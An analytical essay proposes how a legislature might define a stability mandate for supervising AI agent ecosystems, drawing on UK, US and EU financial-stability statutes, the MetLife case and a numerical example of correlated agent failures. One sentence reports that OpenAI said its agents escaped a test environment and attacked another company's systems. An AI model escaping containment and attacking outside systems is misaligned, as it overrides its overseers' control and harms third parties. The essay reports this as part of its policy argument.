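# Defining a statutory stability mandate for AI agent ecosystems

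## What a stability mandate is and why one is proposed for AI agents

A stability mandate is the clause in a statute in which a legislature states what system-wide harm a public supervisor exists to prevent. The familiar examples come from finance, where governments responded to the banking crisis of 2007–08 by setting up bodies to keep the whole financial system working, rather than just individual banks. The law defines each body's purpose in a sentence or two. More recently, researchers and some central bankers have begun to ask whether large populations of AI agents need similar supervision. If they do, legislatures will have to write an equivalent clause, and it is far from obvious what it should include.

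### Agents and what they share

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages, running code or making payments, rather than only producing text. The agents that concern regulators are mostly built around a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes an agent as working in a loop. The model plans a step, the software around it carries out the step with the available tools, and the result goes back to the model, which plans the next step. Someone who asks an agent to book a holiday sets the goal and lets the agent decide how to reach it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls the person's part goal autonomy and the agent's part solution autonomy. Its legal concerns start with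 solution autonomy, because the user can neither foresee how the agent will reach the goal nor get a reliable account afterwards of what it did.

Few organisations build all of this themselves. In the supply chain that Reed and colleagues trace, a developer trains the model, one or more deployers adapt it to a particular use (typically on a cloud provider's machines), and a user such as a bank puts it to work. Nobody in the chain sees all of it. Agents with different owners and different jobs can also depend on the same model or data centre, so two agents that never exchange a message may still fail at the same time. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) raises this possibility for finance, where many institutions may rely on the same clouds, model vendors and data pipelines. Copying increases this risk because an operator can start any number of agents from one specification, and every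 copy inherits any flaw in it. Reid and colleagues see no equivalent in a workforce of independently minded employees.

Agents also affect one another directly, through structured requests between programs, messages in ordinary English, or files that they both edit. Who governs the channel matters most for supervision. A company governs the channels inside it, and the members or the operator govern those on a marketplace with rules that all members have signed. On the open internet, an agent may deal with an unknown counterparty under no common authority. Based on interviews with a selection of firms, Reid and colleagues found that, as of mid-2026, businesses rarely connected agents on purpose, apart from using coding tools that start helper agents to work in parallel. Agents came into contact more or less by accident, in shared documents, calendars and codebases, and consumers' agents had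 begun to appear as "users" of companies' customer services.

An AI agent ecosystem is many agents from different owners, together with the models, clouds, tools and protocols they share. This definition is wider than some academic ones. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu et al., 2026) reserves "society" for large populations of autonomous agents that pursue their own objectives under common rules, and says that no existing population fully qualifies. Agents that meet on the open internet through ad hoc channels don't qualify because they have no shared rules. That limit is reasonable for a research field, but in a statute it would exclude the very agents that nobody governs.

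### Mandate and power

An agent supervisor is a hypothetical public body that would be responsible for the stability of an AI agent ecosystem as a whole. Its mandate would be its purpose as set out in statute, and its powers would be the actions it could take, such as demanding data, giving binding orders or making a firm disconnect a faulty agent.

Lawyers distinguish a body's mandate from its powers, and the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee shows why. The Committee exists to watch for threats to the UK financial system as a whole. Its powers include setting a "countercyclical buffer", extra capital that banks hold in ordinary times and can run down in a slump, and giving Directions to the authority that supervises banks. Parliament could remove the power to set the buffer without changing the Committee's purpose.

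The opposite case, a regulator with powers but no stability mandate, is more instructive. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) for November lists a recommendation from March 2023 that The Pensions Regulator, which oversees workplace pension schemes, should have the remit to take financial stability into account on a continuing basis. The Committee suggested adding this requirement to the regulator's objectives, with the same weight as the other factors it must consider. It also noted that the regulator would need the capacity and capability to fulfil the remit. More than three and a half years later, the recommendation was still outstanding. An authority with strong powers over AI companies could likewise be entitled to inspect any developer but have no duty to examine how different developers' agents affect one another.

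### The parts of a mandate clause

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes the Committee's purpose in three sentences that make a handy specimen. The Committee's main job is to help the Bank meet its objective of financial stability. It does so chiefly by spotting systemic risks, keeping watch on them and reducing them, so that the UK financial system can withstand shocks. "Subject to that", it also backs the government's economic policy. (The underlying statute, and how much it leaves open, is a subject of its own.)

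The mandate first names the system it protects, in this case the UK financial system. The financial sector is fairly easy to identify because banks and exchanges hold licences. An agent ecosystem has no such boundary, so a drafter has to decide whether it includes the cloud provider whose machines run the agents, and whether it includes a hobbyist's agent on a home computer.

The next element of the mandate is the harm it addresses. For the Committee, this is systemic risk, the risk that all or a large part of a system stops performing its function. This definition fits agents less well than it fits finance. Keeping a financial system settling payments and extending credit largely protects the public too, but a population of agents can run without interruption and do damage the whole time. The legislature therefore has to choose whether it wants to keep the agents' services running, protect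 everyone else from the agents, or both. In an emergency, the two aims can call for opposite orders.

The third part is severity, or how serious a problem must be before it falls within the supervisor's remit. The Committee's threshold is the word "systemic", with no figure attached, and the Committee has defined some of its meaning itself. According to the Bank of England, the Committee agreed in November 2026 that intervention should be proportionate, and that the aim was to contain disruption, keep critical services going and recover, without expecting to eliminate the effects of disruption entirely. A statute for agents could likewise leave the threshold to the supervisor, or could fix it in hours of interruption or numbers of people affected.

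In the British example, the words "Subject to that" rank stability above economic policy. Without them, the two aims would have equal rank, and the Committee would have to settle each conflict itself. For an agent supervisor, the aims likely to conflict with stability are innovation, competition and privacy.

Last, the mandate sets limits on what the supervisor may do in the name of stability. A legislature might, for instance, bar it from approving individual products or policing the content of lawful messages between agents.

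Together, these elements would give a basic clause for agents roughly like this one, in which the hard part is defining the bracketed terms: "The supervisor shall protect [system] against [harm] where [severity]; subject to that, it shall support [other aims]; it shall not [limit]."

Four harms could fill the second bracket. In a service outage, people lose something they depend on because agents stop working, or because a model or cloud that many agents share stops working. An economic shock occurs when agents that act alike, or react to one another, push prices, deposits or orders far enough to damage markets and the firms in them. In a security cascade, one compromised agent or component gives an attacker a way into the next. Loss of human control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop AI systems.

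### Why the question is live

In *Agents of change*, a speech to a European Central Bank forum on 30 June, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden (2026) discussed what happens when AI agents trade and pay on people's behalf. Breeden said that "our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that keeping a human in the loop for every action was unlikely to be realistic. On trading, Breeden was concerned with whether the system can observe and contain the agents' resulting behaviour, as well as whether each firm uses its models well. Agents that respond alike to the same trigger could amplify a market fall, and one possible remedy is a market-wide guardrail similar to the circuit breakers that halt trading on exchanges.

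In the speech, Breeden argued that authorities "must keep asking" whether technology-neutral rules are enough, and that more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks "may be needed". Reuters put it more strongly, reporting the speech as a signal that finance needs bespoke AI regulation and as a potential shift after years of the Bank calling existing frameworks sufficient (Seers, 2026).

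Three weeks later, OpenAI reported that a large group of its agents had escaped a test environment and attacked the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face (recounted by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

At its meeting on 19 November, the Financial Policy Committee judged that recent incidents had illustrated the challenges of aligning and controlling both individual agents and "multi-agent dynamics". As agents take on more complex tasks with little human involvement, alone or in groups, the Committee expects a growing risk of misalignment, meaning that agents act in ways their developers and users did not intend. To address this risk, it put forward conventional measures: access controls, monitoring, and rigorous testing by specialists such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

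A second passage in the same Bank of England record is more relevant to a mandate because it concerns agents that do just what their owners want. Such agents could respond to the same news in the same way, speed up deposit withdrawals, and leave firms and authorities less time to react. The Committee noted that individually intended actions could combine to produce destabilising outcomes, including through interactions between agents at different firms. It concluded that someone would need to assess whether system-level safeguards are adequate. One existing safeguard is the UK's regime for critical third parties, which are suppliers outside the financial sector that the Treasury designates for oversight because many financial firms depend on them. The Treasury designated five more on 17 November, but the Committee thinks the regime would only partially address some of the risks from frontier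 AI.

There is a fair case that all this is early. In March 2026 the Committee had found little evidence that finance was using advanced AI in ways that posed systemic risk, and in November adoption in systemically important functions still appeared limited. It also described existing governance as an important foundation to build on, which is not a call for a new supervisor. But the Committee is responsible only for the financial system, so if interacting agents disrupted hospitals or electricity supply, it would be concerned only with the consequences for finance.

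Academic writers have gone further. Much of their case rests on emergence, the idea that a system can behave in ways that nobody could deduce from its parts. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) use scenarios about a smart electricity grid and a welfare system to infer that the effects of interacting agents need assessment at the level of the whole system. The scenarios show how harm could arise, but not how often. Lee and colleagues cite experiments in which populations of language-model agents developed strong collective biases although the individual agents had none, and agents in simulated markets divided the market between them without being told to. These laboratory results come mostly from small and simple settings, but they undercut the assumption that testing agents one at a time is enough.

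Mehta (2026) draws a different argument from bank regulation. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* observes that current AI safety work checks one model or one release at a time and has few tools for risk that builds up across the sector. Mehta proposes an early-warning system with safety requirements that tighten as capabilities rise, at first voluntary and later statutory. The proposal covers AI that laboratories use internally, so it can serve only as a model for agent ecosystems.

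*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) supplies the economic reasoning. In its model, a firm that prevents a failure bears the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit, because prevention also protects others the failure would have reached. Firms therefore spend too little on prevention, and the shortfall grows in proportion to how far failures can spread. Monitoring and after-the-fact detection cannot remove the remaining risk. If the model also assumes that an attacker's gain grows with the number of agents while the cost of attacking stays the same, the risk rises with the number of agents too. The shortfall in prevention is probably the best reason to give responsibility for stability to a public body, because better management inside each firm would not close it. Because the model is theoretical, it cannot establish how large the shortfall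 is in practice.

### What legislatures have done so far

As of December 2026, no legislature is known to have enacted an ecosystem-wide stability mandate for AI agents, and no known bill in the US Congress proposes one. This finding is less certain for the EU, the UK, China and the US states than for Congress, because a less prominent proposal could exist there.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) finds that the definitions of "systemic risk" in the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act overlook risks from interactions between agents. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the AI Act applies the term to individual models, chiefly on the basis of their capabilities, and uses the computing power behind them as a proxy for those capabilities. This test largely leaves out how agents operate once deployed.

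The nearest American proposal is the U.S. Senate's *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act* (2026), which Senators Mark Warner and John Kennedy introduced on 6 August. It would give duties on AI in the financial sector to the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which brings together the main US financial regulators. According to the summary in PRIA's *FAIRR Act*, the council would have to report within 180 days on AI threats, including risks from autonomous agents, and the bill also requires scenario exercises with private firms. The bill includes a stability aim, a supervisor and a mention of agents, but the system it protects is finance, with AI as one source of danger to it.

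Warner's other bill is further from a stability mandate, although it sounds closer to one. The stated purpose of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act* (2026), in its June discussion draft, is to promote competition and reduce the cost to consumers of switching between online services. Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) uses the phrase "connected ecosystem" to mean a market in which agents would have guaranteed access to certain large platforms, owe loyalty to their users, and appear in a Federal Trade Commission registry. If the bill works as intended, more agents will reach more shared platforms, which strengthens the case for having someone monitor the ecosystem as a whole.

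Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler proposed security standards for companies' AI agents in September (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). Democrats, who take control of both chambers in January 2027, are preparing bills on independent testing of advanced systems, consumer safeguards and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

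## How statutes define financial stability and why they leave it open

Anyone drafting a stability mandate for AI agents will probably start from one written for finance, and three of those are worth reading closely. The British one governs the Bank of England and its Financial Policy Committee. The American one, part of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which the Treasury Secretary chairs. The European one created the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the EU's financial system and can issue warnings and recommendations but not orders. Legislators wrote or rewrote all three between 2009 and 2012, soon after the banking crisis, and did not define "financial stability" in any of them.

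### Three texts compared

| | UK: Bank of England Act 1998, sections 2A and 9C | US: Dodd-Frank Act, sections 112 and 113 | EU: Regulation 1092/2010, Article 2(c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System protected | The UK financial system | The US financial system | The EU financial system, for the sake of the real economy and the internal market |
| Harm named | Risk to the system's stability | "Risks" and "emerging threats" to financial stability | "Disruption in the financial system" that does damage outside it |
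| Severity | The whole system or "a significant part" of it | No level given; it is enough that a firm "could pose a threat" | Potential for "serious negative consequences" |
| Left undefined | Stability, resilience, "significant" | Financial stability, risk, threat | Disruption, "serious" |

Section 2A of the *Bank of England Act 1998* gives the Bank the objective of protecting and enhancing the stability of the UK financial system. Before Parliament amended the section through the *Financial Services Act 2012*, the Bank had only to "contribute" to this. The explanatory notes to the 2012 Act attribute the change to the Bank's enhanced role. The 2012 Act also added section 9C to the 1998 Act, which gives the Financial Policy Committee its duty to deal with systemic risks. Section 9C defines a systemic risk as a risk to the stability of the UK financial system, or of a significant part of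 it, but neither section defines stability.

Parliament made the definition less circular by adding examples. Systemic risks "include, in particular", those that come from structural features of markets, such as connections between institutions; those that come from the way risk is spread across the sector; and unsustainable levels of leverage, debt or credit growth. The words "in particular" keep the list open, and a further subsection covers risks whether they arise in the UK or abroad. A drafter could adapt the first two examples for agents without much trouble, since they concern who is connected to whom and who would bear the losses. The third depends on a century or more of experience with borrowing, and there is no equivalent experience with agents yet.

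Section 9C also protects growth by providing that the Committee's stability duties do not "require or authorise" it to act in a way likely to have a significant adverse effect on the financial sector's capacity to contribute to UK growth. The word "authorise" makes this a limit on the Committee's powers rather than just a factor to consider. But the limit is loose, because the Committee itself judges what is likely and only medium- and long-term effects count, so a measure that slows lending for a year may be allowed.

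British ministers also have a regular chance to add to the definition without new legislation. Under the *Financial Services Act 2012*, the Treasury must send the Committee recommendations at least once every calendar year about what the stability objective means or the Committee's responsibility for it. The Committee may decline them if it gives its reasons in writing, and the Treasury must publish the recommendations and the response and lay both before Parliament. The Bank must also write a strategy for meeting the objective, which its directors must review at least every three years, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Strategy* (2023).

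The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025) lists the three purposes Congress gave the Council: to identify risks to US financial stability, to promote market discipline by ending any expectation of government rescues, and to respond to emerging threats. The risks may come from large, interconnected financial companies or from "outside the financial services marketplace". A failure among AI agents in logistics or health care would therefore fall within the Council's purposes, but only if it endangered the financial system.

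Section 113 gives the Council its main power, which is to "designate" a financial company that is not a bank and so put it under the supervision of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Designation requires a two-thirds vote that includes the Treasury Secretary. The Council may designate a company if its financial distress, or the nature, size or mix of its activities, "could pose a threat to the financial stability of the United States". Congress listed factors for the Council to consider, such as leverage and reliance on short-term funding, and ended the list with "any other risk-related factors that the Council deems appropriate".

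The same Congress was evidently able to write a precise test when it wanted one, because it set a numerical threshold for banks. Any bank holding company, meaning a company that owns banks, came under stricter supervision once it had $50 billion in assets. Eight years later Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion.

The EU's definition is the clearest about who gets hurt. In the wording given by EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2017)538* (2017), systemic risk is a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm the real economy of the Union or of a member state "and" the functioning of the internal market. Read literally, the "and" requires both kinds of damage. The collapse of a fund that ruined only its investors would not qualify. The causes, on the other hand, are wide open. All types of financial firms, markets and infrastructure may be systemically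 important "to some degree", and the official summary, EUR-Lex's *European Systemic Risk Board*, describes the Board as discussing risks regardless of their origin. It probably helped that the Board cannot give orders, as nobody stood to lose a licence or raise more capital because of how Article 2(c) came out. (The EU's later AI Act uses "systemic risk" in a different sense, for individual AI models.)

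### The Council's first reading, and MetLife's challenge

In the United States, the Financial Stability Oversight Council has had to decide for itself what "threat to the financial stability of the United States" means. Its 2012 guidance, quoted in Hilary Allen's *Putting the “Financial Stability” in Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2015), required that there be an impairment of financial intermediation (roughly, the channelling of savings to borrowers) or of financial markets, and that the impairment be severe enough "to inflict significant damage on the broader economy".

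The Council described three channels through which one company's troubles could spread to others. Other firms might be exposed to its losses, it might have to sell assets quickly and push down prices for all holders, or it might stop providing a critical service for which customers had no ready substitute. *Too Big for Administrative Law?* (White, 2016) points out that the Council conceded it could not provide broadly applicable metrics for these channels and reserved the right to examine any nonbank financial company, including those below its screening thresholds.

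A court soon held the Council to its own guidance. In December 2014 the Council designated the insurer MetLife, one of only four companies it has ever designated, and MetLife sued. Dodd-Frank allows a court to decide only whether a designation was "arbitrary and capricious", the usual American test of whether an agency reasoned properly. On 30 March 2016, in *MetLife v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington ruled that MetLife's designation was arbitrary and capricious and cancelled it.

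Two of Collyer's reasons were that the Council had departed from its own guidance. In 2012 the Council had committed to using some of its categories of analysis, including leverage, to judge how vulnerable a company was to financial distress. With MetLife, it assumed distress and considered only the consequences. Collyer held that an agency may change its policy but must acknowledge and explain the change. The Council had also promised to look for significant damage to the broader economy. In Collyer's view, it instead added up other firms' exposures to MetLife without estimating what those firms would lose or showing that the losses would significantly damage the economy.

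The remaining reason was that the Council had declined to consider what designation would cost MetLife. The year before, the Supreme Court had ruled in *Michigan v. EPA* that an agency told to regulate where "appropriate" must ordinarily consider cost, and Section 113 also uses "appropriate" in its final factor.

The Council's position was defensible. The test in Section 113 is whether distress at a company "could" threaten stability, which can naturally be read as an instruction to assume the distress and assess what would follow. It is also true that nobody can reliably estimate the probability that a large insurer will fail. The government appealed, but according to the Congressional Research Service, the first Trump administration dropped the case, so no higher court has ruled on Collyer's reasoning.

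Collyer's ruling held the Council to its own published interpretation of the statutory phrase. She did not find the phrase too vague to apply, and her ruling left Congress's wording as open as before. A supervisor with an open mandate may therefore have less freedom than the statute appears to give it, because a court can judge its decisions against its own written interpretation of the mandate.

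### From "significant" to "severe" and back again

The Council rewrote its guidance in 2019, under the first Trump administration. It raised the threshold for damage to the economy from "significant" to "severe". It also committed to weighing costs against benefits and assessing how likely a company was to get into distress before designating it. A court had faulted the Council for omitting both steps. Before designating a company, the Council would first try to address the risky activity across the whole market through existing regulators.

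In 2023, under the Biden administration, the Council removed all of that, along with the explicit requirement of damage to the economy. The Financial Stability Oversight Council (2023) now counted as a "threat" anything that could "substantially impair" the financial system's support for the economy. The Council added "substantially" after the draft, which had defined only "financial stability", as the system's resilience to events that could impair its ability to support economic activity by, for example, handling payments and managing risks. Some commenters pointed out that under this wording even a trivial impairment could count as a threat. The Council kept its definition of stability but accepted that it needed some indicator of significance before using that definition to exercise a power.

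On 25 March 2026 the Council voted unanimously to propose another reversal, which the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) describes as generally a return to the 2019 approach. The proposal, *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), would restore "severe damage" as the threshold for a threat. It would also restore the cost-benefit analysis and the likelihood assessment, although the Council would not have to find that distress was reasonably likely. Sullivan & Cromwell link both the analysis and the assessment to the MetLife ruling.

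A drafter might want to borrow the 2026 draft's distinction between a "risk" to financial stability, which requires the potential for "significant" damage to the economy, and a "threat", which requires the potential for "severe" damage. A risk is enough for the Council to investigate and to press existing regulators to act, but only a threat would justify designating a company. The Council argues that the higher bar suits its strongest power because it has so many milder tools. This makes sense, but the difference between "significant" and "severe" is hard to measure, and the Council itself asked the public what criteria or metrics would show that damage was "severe".

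The Council would also consider "impediments to economic growth and economic security" as a source of risk, which Sullivan & Cromwell identify as a first. By economic security it means the country's ability to preserve "fiscal capacity, productive dynamism, and access to critical resources and markets". The argument is that growth is the best foundation for financial stability, and that economic security supports growth. On this reasoning, a stability body would also watch for unduly burdensome financial regulation, which could put stability at risk by holding back growth.

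Parliament, by contrast, made growth a limit on what the Committee may do about systemic risk under section 9C, but not part of the definition of systemic risk. The difference would matter in a credit boom, which raises growth while it lasts. British law names unsustainable credit growth as a systemic risk, whereas a supervisor working from the American draft could conclude that the rule restraining the boom was the problem. The supervisor could also reach a different conclusion, because the draft adds asset valuations to the vulnerabilities the Council would watch. But none of the three purposes in section 112 mentions growth. The closest support the Council cites is a duty to make yearly recommendations on matters including the efficiency and competitiveness of financial markets.

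The draft would also delete a category called "destabilizing activities". Commenters complained in 2023 that the category was circular, and the Council, which kept it then, now agrees with them. The category's examples included trading that substantially increases volatility, and one supporter valued it because it covered conduct that was deliberate and lawful. The Bank of England is concerned about the same kind of conduct from agents that follow their owners' instructions and still destabilise a market. A drafter who wants to cover such behaviour will need to describe it more specifically than as "destabilising".

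None of this is in force yet. At the Council's meeting on 15 July, members heard a presentation on the public comments and were to "continue to work toward finalizing the guidance", according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). At the next known meeting, on 29 September, they voted on a budget and the minutes (*Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience*, 2026). No final version is known as of early December 2026, so the 2023 interpretation still stands.

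### How economists define stability

Economists had not agreed on a definition of financial stability that legislators could adopt. Garry Schinasi, then at the International Monetary Fund, offered a positive definition in *Defining Financial Stability* (2004). He describes stability as a range rather than a single state. A financial system is within that range as long as it helps the economy perform and can correct imbalances, whether they build up inside the system or result from an outside shock.

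In *Defining and Achieving Financial Stability* (2006), William Allen and Geoffrey Wood define instability first because they thought it was easier to recognise. In an episode of instability, many households, companies or governments fall into financial crises that their own earlier behaviour did not warrant, and the economy as a whole suffers badly. The distinguishing feature of instability, in a line that Hilary Allen quotes, is that "innocent bystanders get hurt". Stability is the condition in which such episodes are unlikely.

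Under Schinasi's definition, a supervisor would study the condition of the system and could be concerned about a weakness before it had caused any losses. Under Allen and Wood's, the supervisor would focus on the people who would bear the losses from a failure, and would have no reason to intervene if a thousand speculators were ruined by their own bets without harming anyone else.

Their version looks easier to adapt for AI agents. Nobody can yet describe a healthy population of interacting agents well enough to say when it has left its normal range, but we can often tell when a bystander has been hurt. Regulators would still have to decide who counts as a bystander, which is awkward if the victim is a company that chose to connect its own agents to everyone else's.

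Official bodies have also disagreed, even when they work together. In 2011 the Council described a stable financial system as one that should neither cause shocks nor amplify them. The Office of Financial Research, the Treasury office that supplies the Council with data, described it as one that functions well enough to provide its "basic tasks for the economy even under stress". Hilary Allen takes the second definition to mean merely the absence of crisis, and warns that people working from different definitions will assess risks differently. Her reading of the second definition is a little harsh, since the ability to perform under stress is surely a kind of resilience. But her warning is reasonable, because an office that wants to know whether shocks get amplified has to collect data on the links between firms, while one that wants to know whether basic services would survive could start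 with data on those services.

### Are there good reasons to leave the term open?

The usual defence of an open definition is that every crisis is different. Senator Mark Warner, who has since turned to legislation on AI agents, told the Senate in 2009 that systemic risk was "a catchall phrase" for risks of all kinds that had in common only their possible effect on whole markets. He did not expect a rigid approach to control them. White recounts that in March 2007 Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress that trouble in subprime mortgages seemed "likely to be contained". Bernanke had perhaps the best view of the financial system and still did not recognise the crisis as it began, so a legislature could hardly have listed its causes in advance.

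The Financial Stability Oversight Council used a similar argument in 2023 when it refused requests for fixed numerical thresholds. Risks vary between sectors, and a figure that is informative in one may be irrelevant in another. Open wording has since let the Council consider AI without any new law. Its members heard from an AI working group at the July 2026 meeting.

These arguments are persuasive against listing causes or fixing numbers, but much weaker against stating the harm. The EU's legislators left the origin of a crisis entirely open and still specified that the real economy must be at risk. Hilary Allen makes a related complaint about Dodd-Frank, whose purposes refer to financial companies and the financial system but never to the wider economy. The Act allows the Council to put the public first but doesn't require it to.

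A second defence is that companies would game a fixed definition. When the threshold was $50 billion in assets, a bank with $49 billion had a reason not to grow. One commenter told the Council in 2023 that even sample metrics would encourage firms to manage their operations to the metrics instead of reducing risk. The Council answered that steps which reduce risk are welcome whatever prompts them. GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric, provides some evidence for this view. It sold $272 billion of assets and cut its short-term funding by 86 percent before the Council lifted its designation. But the Council's answer holds only if the metric tracks risk closely, and early metrics for AI agents may not. For instance, an operator could meet a limit on the number of agents by giving each one more to do. Still, this too is an objection to numerical definitions, since a company cannot rearrange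 its accounts to get around a phrase like "serious negative consequences for the real economy".

Economists do disagree about financial stability, and their disagreement extends to the facts. The economist Andrew Lo reviewed twenty-one books on the 2007–08 crisis and concluded that no single account could explain it. At a Senate hearing in 2009, Mary Schapiro, who then chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, offered a definition of a systemically important institution but conceded that it was too general to reveal much. Yet legislatures often define disputed terms, because they are choosing a public purpose and do not have to settle a scientific question. Parliament, for example, could adopt Allen and Wood's definition of financial stability without proving Schinasi wrong.

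The remaining explanation is political. Congress was divided over whether to give the new job to the Federal Reserve, which Senator Chris Dodd, the bill's sponsor, thought had handled its existing duties poorly. Dodd described systemic risk as "some people's problems" becoming "everybody's problems". Richard Shelby, the senior Republican on Dodd's committee, said it would be "legislative malfeasance" to put a regulator in charge without some consensus on what systemic risk was. Congress set the Council's membership and voting rules but left its members to define systemic risk. This looks like a compromise between legislators who could agree on a committee but not on a definition, though that is an inference from the debate and nobody quite admitted it. The political explanation is convincing, but it doesn't show that leaving the term open was wise.

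White and Hilary Allen both object to the result, for nearly opposite reasons. White worries that such a general concept cannot guide or restrain the people who apply it. (Whether the US Constitution lets Congress delegate so much is a separate dispute.) White does not blame the Council for proceeding case by case, because it has to predict a crisis outside anyone's experience. But that difficulty somewhat weakens the case for a definition as the cure, because a definition settles what a supervisor is looking for without removing the guesswork. If Congress had adopted the EU's wording in 2010, the Council would still have had to guess whether MetLife's failure could seriously harm the economy.

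Hilary Allen wants a statutory definition in order to strengthen the supervisor. She argues that regulators need a statutory reminder of whom they are protecting, because in good times the public forgets about financial crises while the industry stays aware of the cost of regulation. Allen also predicted that without a definition, judges would tend to assess the Council's decisions by what they cost the industry. The MetLife ruling the following year fits that prediction only in part. Judge Collyer did fault the Council for ignoring costs, but her other two reasons concerned promises the Council had broken, which no statutory definition would have excused.

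The American record is the best evidence for Allen's position. In fourteen years, the Council has adopted three readings of one phrase and proposed returning to the second, although Congress never changed the phrase. The Congressional Research Service observes that successive administrations have alternately made designation harder and easier. These swings might have been worse if the people involved had not shared, as Allen puts it, a sense that they wanted to stop financial institutions from collapsing and damaging the broader economy. The members of a new agent supervisor would have no such shared sense. Some would arrive thinking mainly of cloud outages and others of AI systems that nobody can switch off, and under an undefined mandate they could all claim to be following the legislature's intent.

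## When harm belongs to the system and not to one agent

Whatever the harm, every failure happens to a particular agent, and often the company that built or ran that agent could have prevented it. Product rules and contracts exist for such cases. A stability mandate adds something only if part of the harm belongs to the population of agents as a whole, so that a regulator could inspect and pass every agent separately and still miss it.

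### Two ways to supervise the same banks

Microprudential supervision covers the soundness of each firm, while macroprudential supervision covers the soundness of the whole system, including the risks that firms create for one another. Bank supervisors have argued about this distinction for a quarter of a century. *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability* (Crockett, 2000), a speech to banking supervisors in Basel, was an early attempt to define it. Andrew Crockett ran the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, at the time.

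Crockett asked the supervisors to think of the financial system as a portfolio of securities, with each bank as one security. A microprudential supervisor weighs each bank equally and separately. A macroprudential supervisor cares how the portfolio does overall, and so can let a small bank fail but has to watch the largest ones more closely. Above all, a macroprudential supervisor needs to know whether banks are likely to fail together.

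Crockett summed up the microprudential view as holding that a financial system is stable if every institution in it is sound. He thought this standard was too strict, because an occasional failure does little harm and preventing every failure weakens market discipline. Meeting it could also fail to keep the system stable. A bank that tightens its lending in a recession is being prudent, but if every bank does so, the recession deepens and more of their existing loans go bad.

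Borio (2003), in *Towards a macroprudential framework for financial supervision and regulation?*, extended the argument by separating two routes to a crisis. In one, a single firm fails and its failure spreads. In the other, many firms have the same exposure, to property prices for example, and get into trouble at the same time. Theorists had concentrated on the first route, and economists understood the second less well. Borio argued that the second lay behind most of the major crises, including those in Japan, the Nordic countries and East Asia, and did larger and longer-lasting damage.

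For agents, the second route is common exposure: many agents depend on the same model, provider or component, so one fault hits them together. (Failures that spread from agent to agent follow rules of their own, and come up with security.)

Crockett also argued that the two approaches differ much more in their objectives than in their tools. An inspection or a capital rule can serve either one. But supervisors' tools work on one institution at a time, and Crockett suspected that this tempted supervisors to define their goals in terms of individual institutions too. The same temptation exists in AI, where most established safety tests examine one model at a time. A legislature that writes its mandate around the available tests will probably produce a microprudential mandate, even if it calls it something else.

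### Ten thousand agents

Single-agent testing misses the risk that many agents will fail at once. Suppose that shops use 10,000 agents to order their stock, and that each agent fails on 1% of days. On average, 100 agents fail per day, whether they fail for separate reasons or all because of one fault in a model they share. But the daily number of failures varies far more when the cause is a shared fault.

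| | Average failures a day | Standard deviation | Chance that two given agents fail on the same day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, independent faults | 100 | about 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Slightly correlated faults (correlation 0.01) | 100 | about 100 | about 1 in 5,000 |
| One shared fault | 100 | about 995 | 1 in 100 |

Suppose each of 10,000 agents has a 1% chance of failing on any given day. If their faults are independent, the standard deviation, which measures how far the daily number of failures typically strays from its average of 100, is the square root of 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99, or just under 10. Most days have between 80 and 120 failures, and a day with 200 would practically never happen. If the agents all share one fault, either none of them fail or all 10,000 do, so the standard deviation is 10,000 times the square root of 0.01 × 0.99, or about 995. Every agent then fails on one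 day in a hundred on average, or three or four times a year, and none fail on the other days.

An inspector who watched any one agent for 1,000 days would expect about ten failures whether or not the agents fail on the same days. Inspecting that agent more carefully would not reveal the difference. Somebody has to collect dated failure records from several operators and compare them, and no single operator has those records.

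The middle row is probably closer to real life than either extreme. Hardly anyone comparing two agents would notice a correlation of 0.01, yet that correlation between any two agents makes the standard deviation ten times as large in a fleet of 10,000. As the fleet grows from 10,000 agents to a million, the standard deviation falls from 0.1% of the fleet to 0.01% if faults are independent, but stays at about 1% with a correlation of 0.01, however many agents join.

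The long-run number of failures is the same in all three rows, but failures can do more harm when they happen together. Shops can cope with 100 missing orders a day. If all 10,000 orders fail on one morning, there may be no staff to place them by hand and no rival supplier with stock to spare. A mandate therefore needs to refer to failures that happen together, as well as to the total number of failures.

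### Why each firm makes the sensible choice

An externality is a cost that falls on people who had no say in the decision that caused it. *Externalities and Macroprudential Policy* (De Nicolo, Favara and Ratnovski, 2012) sorts the policies proposed after the banking crisis by the externality each was meant to correct. This method is useful for AI agents too, because a drafter who follows it has to state whose decision harms whom.

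Suppose each shop in a fleet of 10,000 chooses between model A, which fails on 1% of days, and model B, which fails on 1.2%, and that the two models fail independently. Every shop has good reason to pick A. If they all do, the whole fleet fails on one day in a hundred. If half of them used B instead, average failures would rise from 100 a day to 110, and half the fleet would fail on about one day in 46. But the whole fleet would fail only about once in 8,300 days, or 23 years.

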